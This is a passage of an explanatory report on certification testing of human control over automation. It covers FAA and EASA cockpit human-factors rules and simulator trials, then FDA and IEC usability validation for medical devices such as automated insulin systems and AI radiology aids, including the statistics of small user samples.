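- It can help the crew detect an error or recover from it, for instance by showing a new flight plan for review before it takes effect.
- It can make the effects of an error obvious while leaving the aircraft able to continue and land safely.
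- It can discourage the error, as with a guard over a switch that disconnects a generator for the rest of the flight.
- It can block the effects, for example by rejecting a radio frequency that does not exist.

The FAA warns that crews may find ways around protections that become a nuisance, and that too many protections could stop pilots from using their judgement in situations the designers did not foresee.

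The US paragraph excludes errors of manual flying skill, malicious or reckless acts, and actions under threat. The 2007 European version, in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, also excludes errors of manual skill, but deals with the other cases by assuming the crew acts in good faith. Both authorities say they sometimes accepted error-prone designs in the past because they expected training to compensate, and that this is often inappropriate.

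### Alerts, disconnection and override

Section 25.1322 sets more specific requirements for alerts. The version that took effect in 1977 covered only coloured lights. The FAA later complained that it did not address tones or voices, or what should happen when several alerts occur together. The present rule requires an alert to let the crew identify the condition and decide what, if anything, to do about it.

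A *warning* is for conditions that pilots must notice and respond to immediately. A *caution* is for conditions they must notice immediately but can respond to later, and an *advisory* may need no response. Warnings are red and cautions are amber or yellow, and both must attract attention through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. Designers must limit other uses of these colours in the cockpit so that alerts stand out, and must minimise false and nuisance alerts.

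Section 25.1329 covers the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight director, which displays steering guidance. It requires a quick-disconnect control for the autopilot on each pilot's control wheel or its equivalent, and one for the autothrottle on the thrust levers. If the autopilot disconnects, each pilot must get a visual and audible warning distinct from all other cockpit warnings, but loss of the autothrottle requires only a caution.

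Engaging the system, changing modes, or disconnecting it in normal conditions may cause no more than a minor disturbance to the flight path. Disconnecting it in rare or abnormal conditions may cause a larger disturbance, but recovery must not demand exceptional skill, alertness or strength. The display must show the current mode, any mode waiting to become active, and any change the system makes by itself. The position of a selector switch is not enough, because the system may have left the mode the pilot selected.

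The rule also covers a pilot who pushes against the automation without disconnecting it, as happened at Nagoya. The autopilot must not create a hazard when a pilot overrides it by force, and pilots must be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force while the autothrottle is working. Engineers can measure much of this with instruments, including the force on a lever and the disturbance after a disconnection, but they need pilots to find out whether anyone notices the change of mode.

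### Choosing how to show compliance

The applicant begins by listing the features that pilots interact with and the tasks each one affects. It then describes how novel, complex and integrated each feature is. A feature can be novel because it uses new technology, needs new procedures, gives crews a new way to interact with a system, or changes what they are responsible for. Complexity depends on what the pilot faces, such as how many items a display shows or how many modes a knob has. Integration is how much the systems depend on each other in ways that affect how the crew operates the aircraft.

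Neither authority's guidance has a scoring scale for these qualities. The applicant and the authority agree on which features need extra scrutiny, and a feature that is both novel and complex will normally need more scrutiny than one that is novel but simple. The applicant then matches each requirement to one or more of the following means of compliance.

| Means | What the applicant provides | Example | Main limitation |
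|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of similarity | A comparison with an approved system | A cursor control identical to one on an existing aircraft | Features approved on separate aircraft may conflict on one flight deck |
| Design description | Drawings, a description of the layout, or a design philosophy | A new alert that follows the existing alerting philosophy | Usually needs support from other evidence |
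| Analysis | Calculations without participants | Whether pilots can see the instruments from their seats | The authority may ask for proof that the method is valid |
| Evaluation | Trials on equipment that may differ from the final design | Whether pilots between 1.58 and 1.91 metres tall can reach every control in a mock-up | The results depend on how closely the equipment represents the aircraft |
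| Test | Trials on equipment that matches the final design, with the authority present | Reflections on the displays in a darkened cockpit | Flight tests give little control over conditions and cannot include unsafe ones |

A simulator can be used for either an evaluation or a test, which differ in whether the relevant parts conform to the final design and whether an official from the authority attends. Analysis alone is not enough for a new way of managing displays, so the FAA recommends a simulator or flight test of typical operations.

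In 2022 the US, European, Brazilian and Canadian authorities agreed on further guidance in *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flight crew*, a document from CATA, their joint group on certifying large transport aircraft. The document's sample entry for a compliance plan concerns a display that shows a vertical slice of the weather up to 100 nautical miles ahead, next to a navigation display that shows weather up to 300. The different ranges might confuse a crew, or the crew might choose a poor new route using the vertical display alone. The sample entry links these possible errors to paragraph (b) and proposes simulator evaluations.

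The authorities wrote the paper because their practices had diverged despite closely aligned rules and guidance. In Europe, applicants did most of the work during development and could earn partial credit before the design was final. Some other authorities were reluctant to give credit for equipment that might still change, and the FAA preferred to reserve the right to evaluate the finished system. In extreme cases, compliance could rest on a single exercise at the end of the programme, when a redesign would be most expensive. The authorities agreed that a plan based on only one test is generally unacceptable, and that early results can count if the applicant knows how the equipment differs from the final design and shows that the differences do not affect the results.

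### Pilots and scenarios

The pilots in these trials represent the airline crews who will use the aircraft. Company test pilots are good at diagnosing faults, but they may already know how the system works and which failures worry its designers. CATA allows them to take part if they behave like ordinary airline pilots, and it wants participants with a wide range of training and experience. The authority must approve how the applicant selects participants.

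Pilots in the trial need training close to that of a pilot qualified on the aircraft type. Otherwise the applicant could blame any mistake on inexperience and learn little about the design. This training makes the trial a fairer test of the equipment, but recently trained crews will not show the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

Testing with a single crew is not acceptable because people vary too much. The agreed minimum for a set of assessments is three to five crews, which can include one from the authority. CATA recommends using as many as practicable. If a flaw confuses one crew in five, a trial with five crews has a 67% chance of revealing it at least once, compared with 49% for three crews. If it confuses one crew in 20, the chance with five crews is only 23%. Small trials are therefore reasonable for finding common problems but will usually miss rare ones.

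Scenario designers start with a requirement and a possible error, then look for realistic conditions that could provoke the error, such as a system failure, a change of instructions from air traffic control or bad weather. Before the real sessions, they run through the scenario to check that it makes operational sense and settle its details. The crew receive the schedule and procedures and hear that the trial is a test of the flight deck rather than of them, but nobody tells them which failures to expect. During the session, they wear headsets and talk to a simulated controller, and the observers do not intervene.

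### What the measures capture

George Cooper and Robert Harper published their scale for rating an aircraft's handling in 1969. Engineers first define desired and adequate performance for a task. For example, desired performance might be holding altitude within 50 feet, and adequate performance within 100 feet. The pilot flies the task and then considers whether the aircraft was controllable, whether adequate performance was possible with a tolerable workload, and whether the handling was satisfactory without improvement. The answers lead to a rating from 1 to 10. Ratings of 1 to 3 are satisfactory, 4 to 6 mean that deficiencies warrant improvement, 7 to 9 that they require it, and 10 that the pilot could lose control.

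The Cooper-Harper scale is useful for the moments after an autopilot disconnects, when the pilot has to fly by hand, but it doesn't measure whether the pilot understood why the autopilot disconnected. Averaging the ratings can hide a deficiency that one pilot thought had to be fixed, since an average of 5 could come from one pilot's 3 and another's 7. Because 25.1302(d) excludes errors of manual skill, the ratings are usually more relevant to the separate rules on handling.

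The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland described in 1988, measures how demanding a task felt. The pilot rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration from 0 to 100. A higher performance score means a worse result. For each of the 15 pairs of factors, the pilot then chooses the one that contributed more to the workload. A factor's weight is the number of times it was chosen.

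Suppose the six ratings, in that order, are 70, 20, 80, 40, 60 and 50, and the weights are 4, 0, 5, 2, 3 and 1. The weighted score is (4 × 70 + 0 × 20 + 5 × 80 + 2 × 40 + 3 × 60 + 1 × 50) ÷ 15, or 66. Many researchers skip the weights, which would give 53 here, so they need to state which version they used.

Workload scores can identify a crew with too much to do, but not a crew who feel relaxed because they haven't noticed a problem. According to CATA, some applicants had looked only at workload. The authorities agreed that this isn't enough and that nobody should draw a direct conclusion about compliance with 25.1302 from a workload scale alone.

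Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), introduced in 1988, tests what the pilot knows. The experimenter freezes the simulator at an unexpected moment, blanks the displays and asks, for example, what the current speed is, whether the autothrottle is controlling it, and what the speed will be in 20 seconds. These questions test perception, understanding and prediction, and the experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's data.

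SAGAT can reveal a false belief before it leads to a mistake. However, a pilot may forget something during the freeze that they could normally check with a glance at the display, and the questions can prompt the pilot to watch particular items afterwards. Freezing the simulator also conflicts with CATA's advice to avoid interruptions unless the objective requires them. An applicant could use SAGAT in separate runs and leave the runs that measure responses uninterrupted.

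Response time is easy to record but hard to interpret, because a pilot can respond quickly and still misunderstand the problem. The analyst also has to decide when the clock starts and whether it stops at the first action or the first correct one.

Error counts have a different weakness, since they depend heavily on the scenario. The FAA notes that a trial without errors may have been too simple. Errors may mean that the design, procedures or training need to change, but they may also result from an unrealistically hard scenario or from participants having had too little training.

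CATA therefore asks for a trained observer to record behaviour and then interview the crew. The observer notes mistakes, hesitation, unexpected strategies and remarks such as "why is it doing that?" The interview helps explain them if the observer asks neutral questions. "What did you think was controlling the speed?" is better than "Did you realise that the autothrottle had failed?", which gives away the answer. Questionnaires that pilots fill in themselves are not enough, because pilots do not notice all their own errors.

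### One scenario from requirement to verdict

In a hypothetical example, a faulty signal makes the autothrottle hold idle thrust during the final approach. The pilots' displays still show the correct speed, and a low-speed warning sounds at 125 knots. The aircraft loses one knot each second and stalls at 108 knots, and the engines need eight seconds to recover.

The applicant wants to show compliance with 25.1322, which requires the warning to help the crew work out what to do, and with 25.1302(c), which requires that the crew be able to understand the system and intervene. It chooses a simulator because provoking a possible stall near the ground would be dangerous in flight. Before the trial, it sets two conditions for success. The pilot must push the levers forward within nine seconds of the warning, and the crew must be able to explain afterwards what went wrong.

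Five crews fly an ordinary approach. Air traffic control gives them a late runway change, which keeps both pilots busy, and the fault begins as they settle into the new approach.

| Crew | Levers pushed forward | Lowest speed | What the observer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 seconds before the warning | 123 knots | Notices the falling speed |
| B | 4 seconds after | 113 knots | Acts without hesitation |
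| C | 6 seconds after | 111 knots | Checks the autothrottle display first |
| D | 7 seconds after | 110 knots | Asks "is it still in speed mode?" |
| E | Not before the stall | 108 knots | Selects a higher speed and waits for thrust |

Crew A did well, but its result provides no evidence about the warning because the crew acted before it sounded. In the interview, the pilot flying in crew E explained that the display still showed "SPEED" in green, so he assumed that the autothrottle was working and needed a higher target. Crews C and D also looked at that word and wondered whether to trust it. Crew E's workload score for the period before the warning was the second lowest of the five, so a report based on workload would have missed the problem.

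The verdict should be that the applicant has not shown compliance, because the trial found a design problem with a serious consequence. Three crews with the same training looked to the same misleading word for an explanation. The applicant could therefore not argue convincingly that crew E needed more training, or that the design is acceptable because four of the five crews avoided a stall.

The engineers change the system so that the low-speed warning also disconnects the autothrottle and removes the word "SPEED". They have to check that the resulting caution does not distract from the warning, and reopen the safety assessment in case the autothrottle now disconnects when it shouldn't. The applicant then repeats the trial with five new crews, because the original crews know about the fault. All five push the levers within three to six seconds of the warning and explain the failure correctly.

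An authority could reasonably accept this result for 25.1302 if the simulator represents the final design well enough. But five successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 45%. The main support for the finding is that the observers identified what misled crew E, the engineers removed it, and no later crew showed the same confusion. This is good evidence that the redesign fixed that problem, but it falls far short of showing that crews would miss the warning less than once in 4,000 times, the rate implied by the safety assessment.

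### Judgement or a pass mark

The rule sets no acceptable number of errors, minimum SAGAT score or maximum response time. The FAA says it is "not feasible to establish criteria for error frequency" in these evaluations, and it expects applicants who use numerical error predictions to show that their method is valid.

Assessors' judgement has advantages over a fixed error limit. If the regulation allowed one error per ten approaches, an applicant could pass by choosing easier approaches. Two designs could also have the same error count even if pilots of one mistyped a frequency and corrected it while pilots of the other lost track of their speed. An experienced assessor can tell these cases apart, and can take one crew's confusion seriously when its cause is likely to affect other crews.

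But relying on judgement also makes the outcome depend on the assessor. The FAA acknowledges that requirements involving human abilities are often open to interpretation, and the dispute that led to the CATA paper shows that authorities can interpret nearly identical text differently. An applicant can work on a design for years without knowing exactly what will satisfy the assessor. An assessor who wants to refuse approval has no agreed figure to cite, which may be awkward late in an expensive programme.

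The case for measured thresholds is strongest when the aircraft's behavior determines how long a crew has to respond. The nine-second limit in the autothrottle example comes from the aircraft and its engines, not from anyone's opinion of what a good pilot should achieve. A crew that takes 13 seconds has responded too late, even if the assessors think the crew handled the situation well.

The existing guidance allows such thresholds. The FAA tells applicants to state objectives and assumptions before a trial, and refers to success criteria that a demonstration must satisfy. An authority could therefore require a numerical deadline wherever the safety assessment gives one, without setting a general pass mark for pilots. It would still have to judge whether the scenario was realistic and whether a near miss revealed a design problem. A universal limit on errors would be much harder to defend,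 particularly with only five crews.

### The guidance in 2025 and 2026

The basic US requirement has not changed since 2013, and the FAA still lists the circular from that year as active, but some of the circular's references are out of date. It cites AC 25-11A on displays and AC 25.1329-1B on flight guidance, while the FAA's list of policy and guidance, *Human Factors in Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)*, gives the later editions 25-11B and 25.1329-1C. An applicant who follows the circular should therefore check whether each document it cites has a later edition.

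European guidance has changed more. EASA's *Regular update of CS-25* (2022) proposed amending CS 25.1302 and publishing new text on acceptable means of compliance, with explanatory material and examples of compliance matrices. EASA then issued *CS-25 Amdt 28* (2023), a new amendment to its specifications for large aeroplanes. Each amendment applies to applications submitted after it takes effect, so two aircraft under assessment at the same time may have to meet different versions. FlightGlobal's *EASA demands rigour in crew behaviour assumptions during aircraft certification* reports that EASA has also proposed a structured method for validating assumptions about crew behaviour.

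Another proposal, EASA's *Regular update of CS-25* (2026), would change the rule and guidance on crew alerting. It also covers autopilots that follow a false signal from the radio beam used to guide aircraft down to the runway. EASA limits these regular updates to mature and uncontroversial subjects, so they are unlikely to introduce a numerical standard of pilot performance.

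## Testing clinicians' and patients' control of medical devices

The users of one medical device may have little in common, whereas pilots in a certification trial hold similar licences and have trained for the same aircraft. A specialist nurse may set up an insulin pump, a teenager may wear it, and a parent may have to respond to its alarm at night. The manufacturer therefore has to identify the users before it can test whether they control the device.

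The international standard for this work, IEC 62366-1 (published in 2015 and amended in 2020), uses the term "usability engineering". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prefers "human factors engineering" but treats the terms as interchangeable. Its main guidance is *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). Manufacturers can take a different approach if it satisfies the law.

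Automated insulin dosing, for example, needs thorough tests of both the machine and its users. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In a typical system, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose every five minutes, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it through a fine tube called an infusion set. Too much insulin can make the wearer unconscious, and too little can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Most systems still rely on the wearer to enter the amount of carbohydrate in each meal.

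### Users, settings and critical tasks

IEC 62366-1 starts with a *use specification*, a description of the patients, the users, the places of use and how the device works. For the insulin system, the places include a dark bedroom and a noisy street. Diabetes can damage eyesight and the nerves in the fingers, so the FDA recommends including people with such limitations in the tests. If a manufacturer decides not to design for them, it should state in the labelling what abilities a user needs.

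The manufacturer then lists the users' tasks and looks for ways each could go wrong. Its specialists break tasks into steps, study complaints about similar products, interview users and watch them at work. The FDA defines a *critical task* as one that could cause serious harm if someone does it incorrectly or not at all. The table shows part of such an analysis for a hypothetical insulin system.

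| Task | Possible use error | Possible harm | Critical? | Design response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter a meal | Enters 80 grams of carbohydrate instead of 8 | Severe low glucose | Yes | Confirmation of unusually large entries |
| Fill a new infusion set | Fills it while it is attached to the body | Overdose | Yes | A step that requires disconnection first |
| Respond to a lost sensor signal | Believes that dosing is still automatic | High or low glucose | Yes | A distinct alert and mode display |
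| Choose a screen colour | Picks the wrong one | None | No | None |

Only the severity of the harm determines whether a task is critical. ISO 14971 also takes probability into account, but the FDA considers the probability of a use error very difficult to determine. Many errors are impossible to anticipate until someone watches people use the device.

IEC 62366-1 uses a slightly different unit, the *hazard-related use scenario*, which is a sequence of tasks and conditions that could lead to harm. The manufacturer can include all of these scenarios in the final test or choose a subset by severity.

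The FDA's definition of use error excludes results that a device failure alone caused. A patient who ignores a valid alarm makes a use error even if a fault set off the alarm. The definition therefore allows a user test to include automation failures, but the manufacturer has to think of including them.

### Formative tests

Formative tests take place during development, while the design is still easy to change. Participants might try a cardboard model, then a screen mock-up, then a working prototype. In a *cognitive walk-through*, a facilitator guides them through the tasks and asks them to describe their thoughts. In simulated-use tests, participants work more independently. They might attach an infusion set to a foam pad and program the pump without help.

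Company employees can take part at this stage, but the FDA warns that they may know the product too well or be reluctant to criticise it. The results help designers find problems but don't give reliable error rates, because the design is still changing and the participants may be unusually careful.

When designers find a problem, the FDA refers them to ISO 14971's order of preference, which puts safer design first. The agency suggests, among other things, automating functions that people often get wrong. This can eliminate a use error, but it also removes the practice that Bainbridge thought operators needed to take over later. If a pump calculates every dose, its wearer has fewer chances to make an arithmetic mistake but also less reason to remember how to do the calculation. The manufacturer should then add calculating a dose when the automation is unavailable to the device's critical tasks.

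### The final validation test

The last test is *human factors validation*, or *summative evaluation* in IEC 62366-1. The FDA expects it to cover every critical task under realistic conditions, with participants who represent the real users and a device interface that represents the final design. The manufacturer must define success for each task in advance.

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. For the insulin system, children, adult patients, parents and nurses might be four groups, which would require at least 60 participants. Participants should normally live in the United States, since other countries may use different units, language and clinical practices. The manufacturer's employees should not take part unless all the real users would be employees, as with some service equipment.

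Test participants' training must resemble what real users would get. If most users would get none, participants should get none. Otherwise, some time should pass between training and testing so that participants can forget some of what they learned. A lunch break is sometimes enough, but the FDA recommends a day or more for some products. Even a test held several days after training would not measure the loss of skill over years that Bainbridge described.

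During the test, the facilitator does not help participants or ask them to think aloud, because neither happens in real use. Participants can read the instructions, but nobody tells them to. Observers record use errors, repeated attempts, confusion and *close calls*, in which someone makes a mistake but recovers before it causes harm. They time a task only if speed matters clinically, as it does with a defibrillator.

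Some knowledge does not show in behaviour, so the facilitator also asks open questions. The answer to "What is the pump doing now?", for example, could reveal that a participant thinks the pump is still dosing automatically when it has stopped. As with pilots, interviews at the end supplement observation but cannot replace it.

### From a use error to a decision

The manufacturer has to find the cause of each error and decide whether a better design would prevent it. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start to flush an infusion set before disconnecting it from the patient. In interviews, they say the on-screen options confused them, and two participants who did the task correctly say the same. The manufacturer changes the screen and tests it again, and nobody repeats the mistake.

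The interviews are more useful to the designers than an error rate of three in 15 would be, because they show which part of the screen needs to change. The two participants who avoided the error are also evidence against the design, though they would count as successes in a simple tally.

In another of the FDA's examples, a user ignores a warning that a device is overheating because he has seen too many false alarms to believe it. The user makes the immediate error, but the best solution is to make the alarm more accurate. An assessor should therefore check that the engineers responsible for the machine learn what caused the error, because a clearer manual would do little to help.

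A manufacturer can't dismiss a serious error by promising better instructions or more training unless it has data showing that they work. It also can't postpone a practical correction until the next model. It can classify an error as a test artefact if something unrealistic in the test caused it, but classifying many errors this way would suggest that the whole test was unrealistic.

The FDA accepts *residual risk*, the risk left after these measures, only if reducing it further is impossible or impractical and the benefits of the device outweigh it. In the FDA's example, several people testing a glucose meter do not disinfect their finger before pricking it. They have read the warning and know about infection, but one explains, "that's just not how I do it." Another change to the interface probably wouldn't persuade them, and the benefit of measuring glucose outweighs the risk, so the manufacturer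 can keep the design as it is.

### What 15 clean results mean

Suppose each user independently has probability *p* of making a particular error. The chance that *n* users all avoid it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.10 and 15 users, this is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. If a design causes one user in ten to make a dangerous error, then no user would make that error in about one in five tests of this size.

| True error probability | Chance that 15 users all avoid it | Users needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once |
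|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5% | 9 |
| 20% | 3.5% | 14 |
| 10% | 21% | 29 |
| 5% | 46% | 59 |
| 1% | 86% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98.5% | 2,995 |

The same formula gives an upper limit for the error rate after a test with no errors. Setting (1 − *p*)¹⁵ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 18%, so fifteen error-free results rule out only error rates above that level at 95% confidence. If 100,000 people used the device once a day, even a 1% error rate would mean 1,000 errors a day.

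Manufacturers cannot improve this figure simply by combining groups. Sixty error-free results would rule out error rates above about 5% if all participants were equally likely to make an error, but manufacturers test nurses and children separately because their error rates probably differ.

The FDA accepts the small number of participants because it uses the test to look for design faults. It describes validation as primarily qualitative and does not use it to measure error rates or apply a numerical pass mark. The agency relies partly on an experiment by Laura Faulkner, published in 2003, in which 60 people used a timesheet program. She repeatedly drew random samples of these users and counted how many of the known problems each sample had found. Samples of 15 found 97% of the problems on average and at least 90%, while samples of five found 86% on average and as few as 55%. Doubling the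 sample to 30 added only about two percentage points to the average.

This is reasonable evidence that the benefit of adding participants falls quickly when the aim is to find common problems, but it is weaker evidence about rare ones. The known problems were only those that the 60 users had encountered, and an error that each user had a 1% chance of making would have a 55% chance of never appearing. A timesheet program is also very different from a medical device. The FDA acknowledges that the usual formulas rest on unrealistic assumptions, and calls 15 participants a practical minimum.

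A test with 15 users can support a claim that the manufacturer looked seriously for design faults, but not a claim that users rarely make mistakes. This matters when the risk analysis relies on the user. Suppose a manufacturer reduces its estimate of harm tenfold because it expects nine in ten patients to notice a fault. Fifteen successes would not establish that rate at 95% confidence. The manufacturer would need to test 29 participants and find that every one noticed a realistic fault they did not expect.

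### Which results reach the FDA

A manufacturer may have to do a user test but not have to send the results to the FDA. New guidance issued on 29 May 2026 sets out what human-factors evidence a submission should contain, and applies to submissions received from 1 August. The 2016 guidance on how to do the tests remains in force. The FDA explained the new guidance at a public briefing, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026).

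The new guidance has three submission categories:

- Category 1 is for a change that does not affect the interface, users, uses, settings, training or labelling. The manufacturer gives a conclusion and a short summary.
- Category 2 is for a device without critical tasks, or a change that does not affect them. It also covers devices with critical tasks if there is a good reason not to submit a new validation test. The manufacturer explains its reasoning.
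- Category 3 requires a full report, including the validation test.

If a device has new or affected critical tasks, the manufacturer considers the interface's history, its complexity, and whether existing safeguards are adequate. For instance, an implanted drug pump with a larger reservoir but the same dosing and programming belongs in category 2. Replacing its programming screen with a colour touchscreen would put it in category 3.

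This extra decision was the main change from the 2022 draft, under which a critical task led directly to category 3. Lenz (2026) pointed out in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* that the considerations leave room for disagreement. In her experience, FDA reviewers expect to see user studies, so she advised manufacturers to have the results ready even if they think they can leave them out.

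An assessor outside the FDA should not treat a category 1 submission as evidence that the device passed a new user test. The category determines only what the manufacturer sends, and a short summary may refer entirely to tests of an earlier version.

### Devices that adjust treatment themselves

An automated insulin system is a *physiologic closed-loop* device. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) uses this term for a system that measures something in the body and automatically adjusts treatment to change or maintain it. The main standard for developing the controller is IEC 60601-1-10, which the FDA recommended in its 2021 draft, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

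Engineers judge a controller partly by its response to a disturbance. Suppose the target glucose is 110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). After a meal raises glucose, the controller brings it down to 85 before it settles at 112 three hours later. The overshoot is 25 mg/dL, the settling time is three hours and the remaining deviation is 2 mg/dL. A large overshoot would be dangerous even if average glucose were excellent.

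An insulin controller needs tests on many different patients, since one person may respond to insulin much more strongly than another. In 2008 the FDA accepted a computer simulation of 300 adults, adolescents and children, developed by the universities of Virginia and Padova, in place of animal tests for these controllers. Engineers can also use *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, which connects the real controller to a simulated patient whose glucose responds to each dose. This lets them interrupt the sensor signal or make it drift without endangering anyone.

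When the device detects a fault and stops automatic control, it enters a *fallback mode*. An insulin system, for example, might deliver a preset amount every hour. Automatic control may have paused insulin because glucose was falling, so returning to the preset rate could lower glucose further. The wearer therefore needs to know that the mode has changed, what the pump is delivering and what to do next.

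The controller enters fallback mode only if it detects a fault. It can detect that the sensor has stopped transmitting, but if the sensor gives a believable reading that is 60 mg/dL too high, the controller may keep giving extra insulin and never enter fallback. The wearer might notice symptoms and check with a finger-prick test, or might trust the display.

The FDA's guidance defines two ways that trust in automation can go wrong. As RegDesk, a regulatory information service, quotes the definitions, *automation bias* is a tendency to believe information from automation without verifying it, and *complacency* is monitoring automation less often or less carefully because an error seems unlikely. Participants who first see a device on the day of a test have little time to develop either.

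### Controller tests and user tests for an insulin system

The US regulation for controllers that work with separate insulin pumps and sensors, 21 CFR 862.1356, requires both clinical performance data and a human factors study. The manufacturer must also show that treatment remains safe when the connection between components fails. The following table shows how the two kinds of tests could handle the same events.

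| Event | Controller test | User test |
|---|---|---|
| A meal | Give virtual patients meals of different sizes and record their glucose | Ask participants to enter a meal and watch for wrong amounts |
| Lost sensor signal | Cut the signal and check the fallback rate and alert | See whether participants notice the alert and can explain what the pump is doing |
| Believable but wrong reading | Add an error to the signal and measure the effect on dosing | Describe symptoms that conflict with the display and see whether participants check their glucose |
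| Infusion set that has come loose | Stop insulin reaching the simulated patient and record when an alert appears | See whether participants suspect the set, replace it and give insulin another way |
| Usual measures | Glucose levels, overshoot and delay before an alert | Use errors, close calls and explanations |

A loose infusion set can be hard to detect because insulin leaking onto the skin may not raise the pressure the pump measures. The controller responds to rising glucose by increasing insulin delivery, which is correct given the data it receives. Suppose a high-glucose alert appears after two hours and all 15 participants in a user test can replace the set when asked. The separate tests of the controller and the users would both show good results.

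At home, however, nobody asks the wearer to replace the infusion set. Experienced wearers have seen the controller correct high glucose many times, so they may think it sensible to wait another hour. A useful test would have to show participants the rising glucose readings without naming the fault, and include people who have used automatic dosing for months. It would measure how long participants took to restore insulin, and compare that with the time available before serious harm.

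A clinical trial tests the system and its users together to some extent. In a six-month trial published in 2019, Sue Brown and colleagues randomly assigned 112 people to an automated system and 56 to a pump and sensor without automatic control. The share of time that participants' glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% in the automated group and stayed at 59% in the other. One person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis after an infusion set failed.

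The trial is strong evidence that the system improved glucose control in everyday use, but it has much less power to measure rare failures of supervision. The automated group contributed about 56 person-years, so a serious event that happened once every 100 person-years would have had a 57% chance of not appearing. The FDA also cautions that participants in clinical studies usually get different training and closer supervision than ordinary users. The user test can deliberately expose people to rare events, but it lasts only an hour or two, which is too short for them to develop the trust that builds up over months.

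### Describing a device's autonomy

IEC TR 60601-4-1, published in 2017, helps assessors determine how much a person still has to do, which the term *closed-loop* does not specify. It describes a medical device's *degree of autonomy* and separates four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and executing it. These resemble the four stages of automation in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's model, although the technical report treats generating and selecting options as separate functions.

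| Function | Between meals | At a meal |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The sensor measures glucose | The sensor measures glucose, and the wearer estimates carbohydrates |
| Generate options | The algorithm calculates possible doses | The algorithm suggests a dose |
| Select | The algorithm chooses | The wearer accepts or changes it |
| Execute | The pump delivers insulin | The pump delivers insulin |

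The same product therefore has different degrees of autonomy at different times, so a single label such as "semi-autonomous" would hide what the wearer has to do. Test designers can also use the table to decide which skills to test. The wearer needs to be able to judge a suggested meal dose, while between meals the important skill is recognising that automatic selection has stopped or gone wrong.

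The technical report also recommends that manufacturers consider the operator's *situation awareness*, which the SAGAT method measures in pilots. If a person's sensor signal has just disappeared, situation awareness would mean noticing the loss, knowing that the pump has returned to its preset rate, and realising that glucose may fall overnight. An alert that only reads "signal lost" would help the person notice the loss, but they would have to remember the change in pump rate and the overnight risk themselves.

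The technical report gives guidance and sets no requirements for certification. It also has no pass mark for situation awareness. A manufacturer could measure this with SAGAT but would still have to decide which wrong answers are dangerous.

### AI that advises a clinician

Many AI-enabled devices leave the final decision to a clinician. For example, software might mark suspicious areas on an X-ray while a radiologist makes the diagnosis. Testers can measure the software's *stand-alone* performance by running it on images with known diagnoses and counting its mistakes. A *reader study* measures how well clinicians do with and without the software.

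The FDA has separate guidance documents for computer-assisted detection devices in radiology. *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) covers the whole submission, including stand-alone testing, and *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2020) covers clinicians' use of the device.

The two measurements can differ considerably. Suppose 100 scans each contain one tumour. A radiologist working alone finds 80, and the software alone finds 90, including 15 of the 20 the radiologist missed.

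| What the radiologist does | Tumours found |
|---|---|
| Keeps all 80 findings and accepts all 15 additional correct marks | 95 |
| Keeps all 80 but accepts only 6 of the 15 | 86 |
| Accepts 6 of the 15 and, by searching unmarked areas less carefully, misses 4 tumours they would have found alone | 82 |

The software's accuracy is 90% in every row, so an assessor who knows only that figure can't tell whether it will help a lot or hardly at all. The example leaves out false alarms, which a real study must count because a radiologist could find more tumours by calling almost everything suspicious.

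In a common design, several readers interpret the same cases with and without the software, some weeks apart so that they forget the images. Researchers often compare the area under the *receiver operating characteristic* curve, which is the probability that a reader will rate a randomly chosen diseased case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. Using many readers matters because the software may help a novice and distract an expert.

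Experience with mammography shows why laboratory results are not enough. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues reported on about 626,000 US mammograms. Radiologists had read most of them with an older kind of detection software. They found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, so the study showed no sign of a benefit. It was observational, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

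More recent software has done better. In MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, screening with AI detected 338 cancers, compared with 262 in a control group of almost the same size. The software also determined which mammograms needed two readers, and reading work fell by 44%. The trial therefore supports that arrangement of software and staff, and a clinic that used the same software differently could get a different result.

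### The FDA's position in October 2026

In January 2025 the FDA announced draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, covering development and the contents of submissions. Research Collective, a human-factors consultancy, highlighted the FDA's warning that such devices may create "distinct information comprehension risks". For example, a doctor might read a risk score of 80 as an 80% chance of disease when it means only that the patient ranks above 80% of others. Testing whether the doctor can find the score on the screen would miss this mistake.

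The draft is not yet final. The FDA put it on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on 2 October that finishing it was now among the agency's top priorities for the following 12 months. Until the guidance is final, manufacturers can use the draft to anticipate what reviewers may ask, but they should not present it as an established requirement.

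The human-factors guidance that the FDA did finish in 2026 has an awkward consequence for AI. In one of the FDA's examples of category 1, a manufacturer improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the digestive tract but leaves the interface unchanged, so the human-factors part of the submission needs only a conclusion and summary.

The reasoning is sound if the concern is whether doctors can still read the display, but a better algorithm may change how much they rely on it. If the software used to miss one lesion in six and now misses one in 30, a doctor may search less carefully and become less likely to find the lesions it still misses. An ordinary validation test with 15 users would probably not detect this either. Detecting it would take a reader study, which belongs with the evidence on clinical performance. An assessor should therefore check that a category 1 decision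 has not become a reason to omit such a study.

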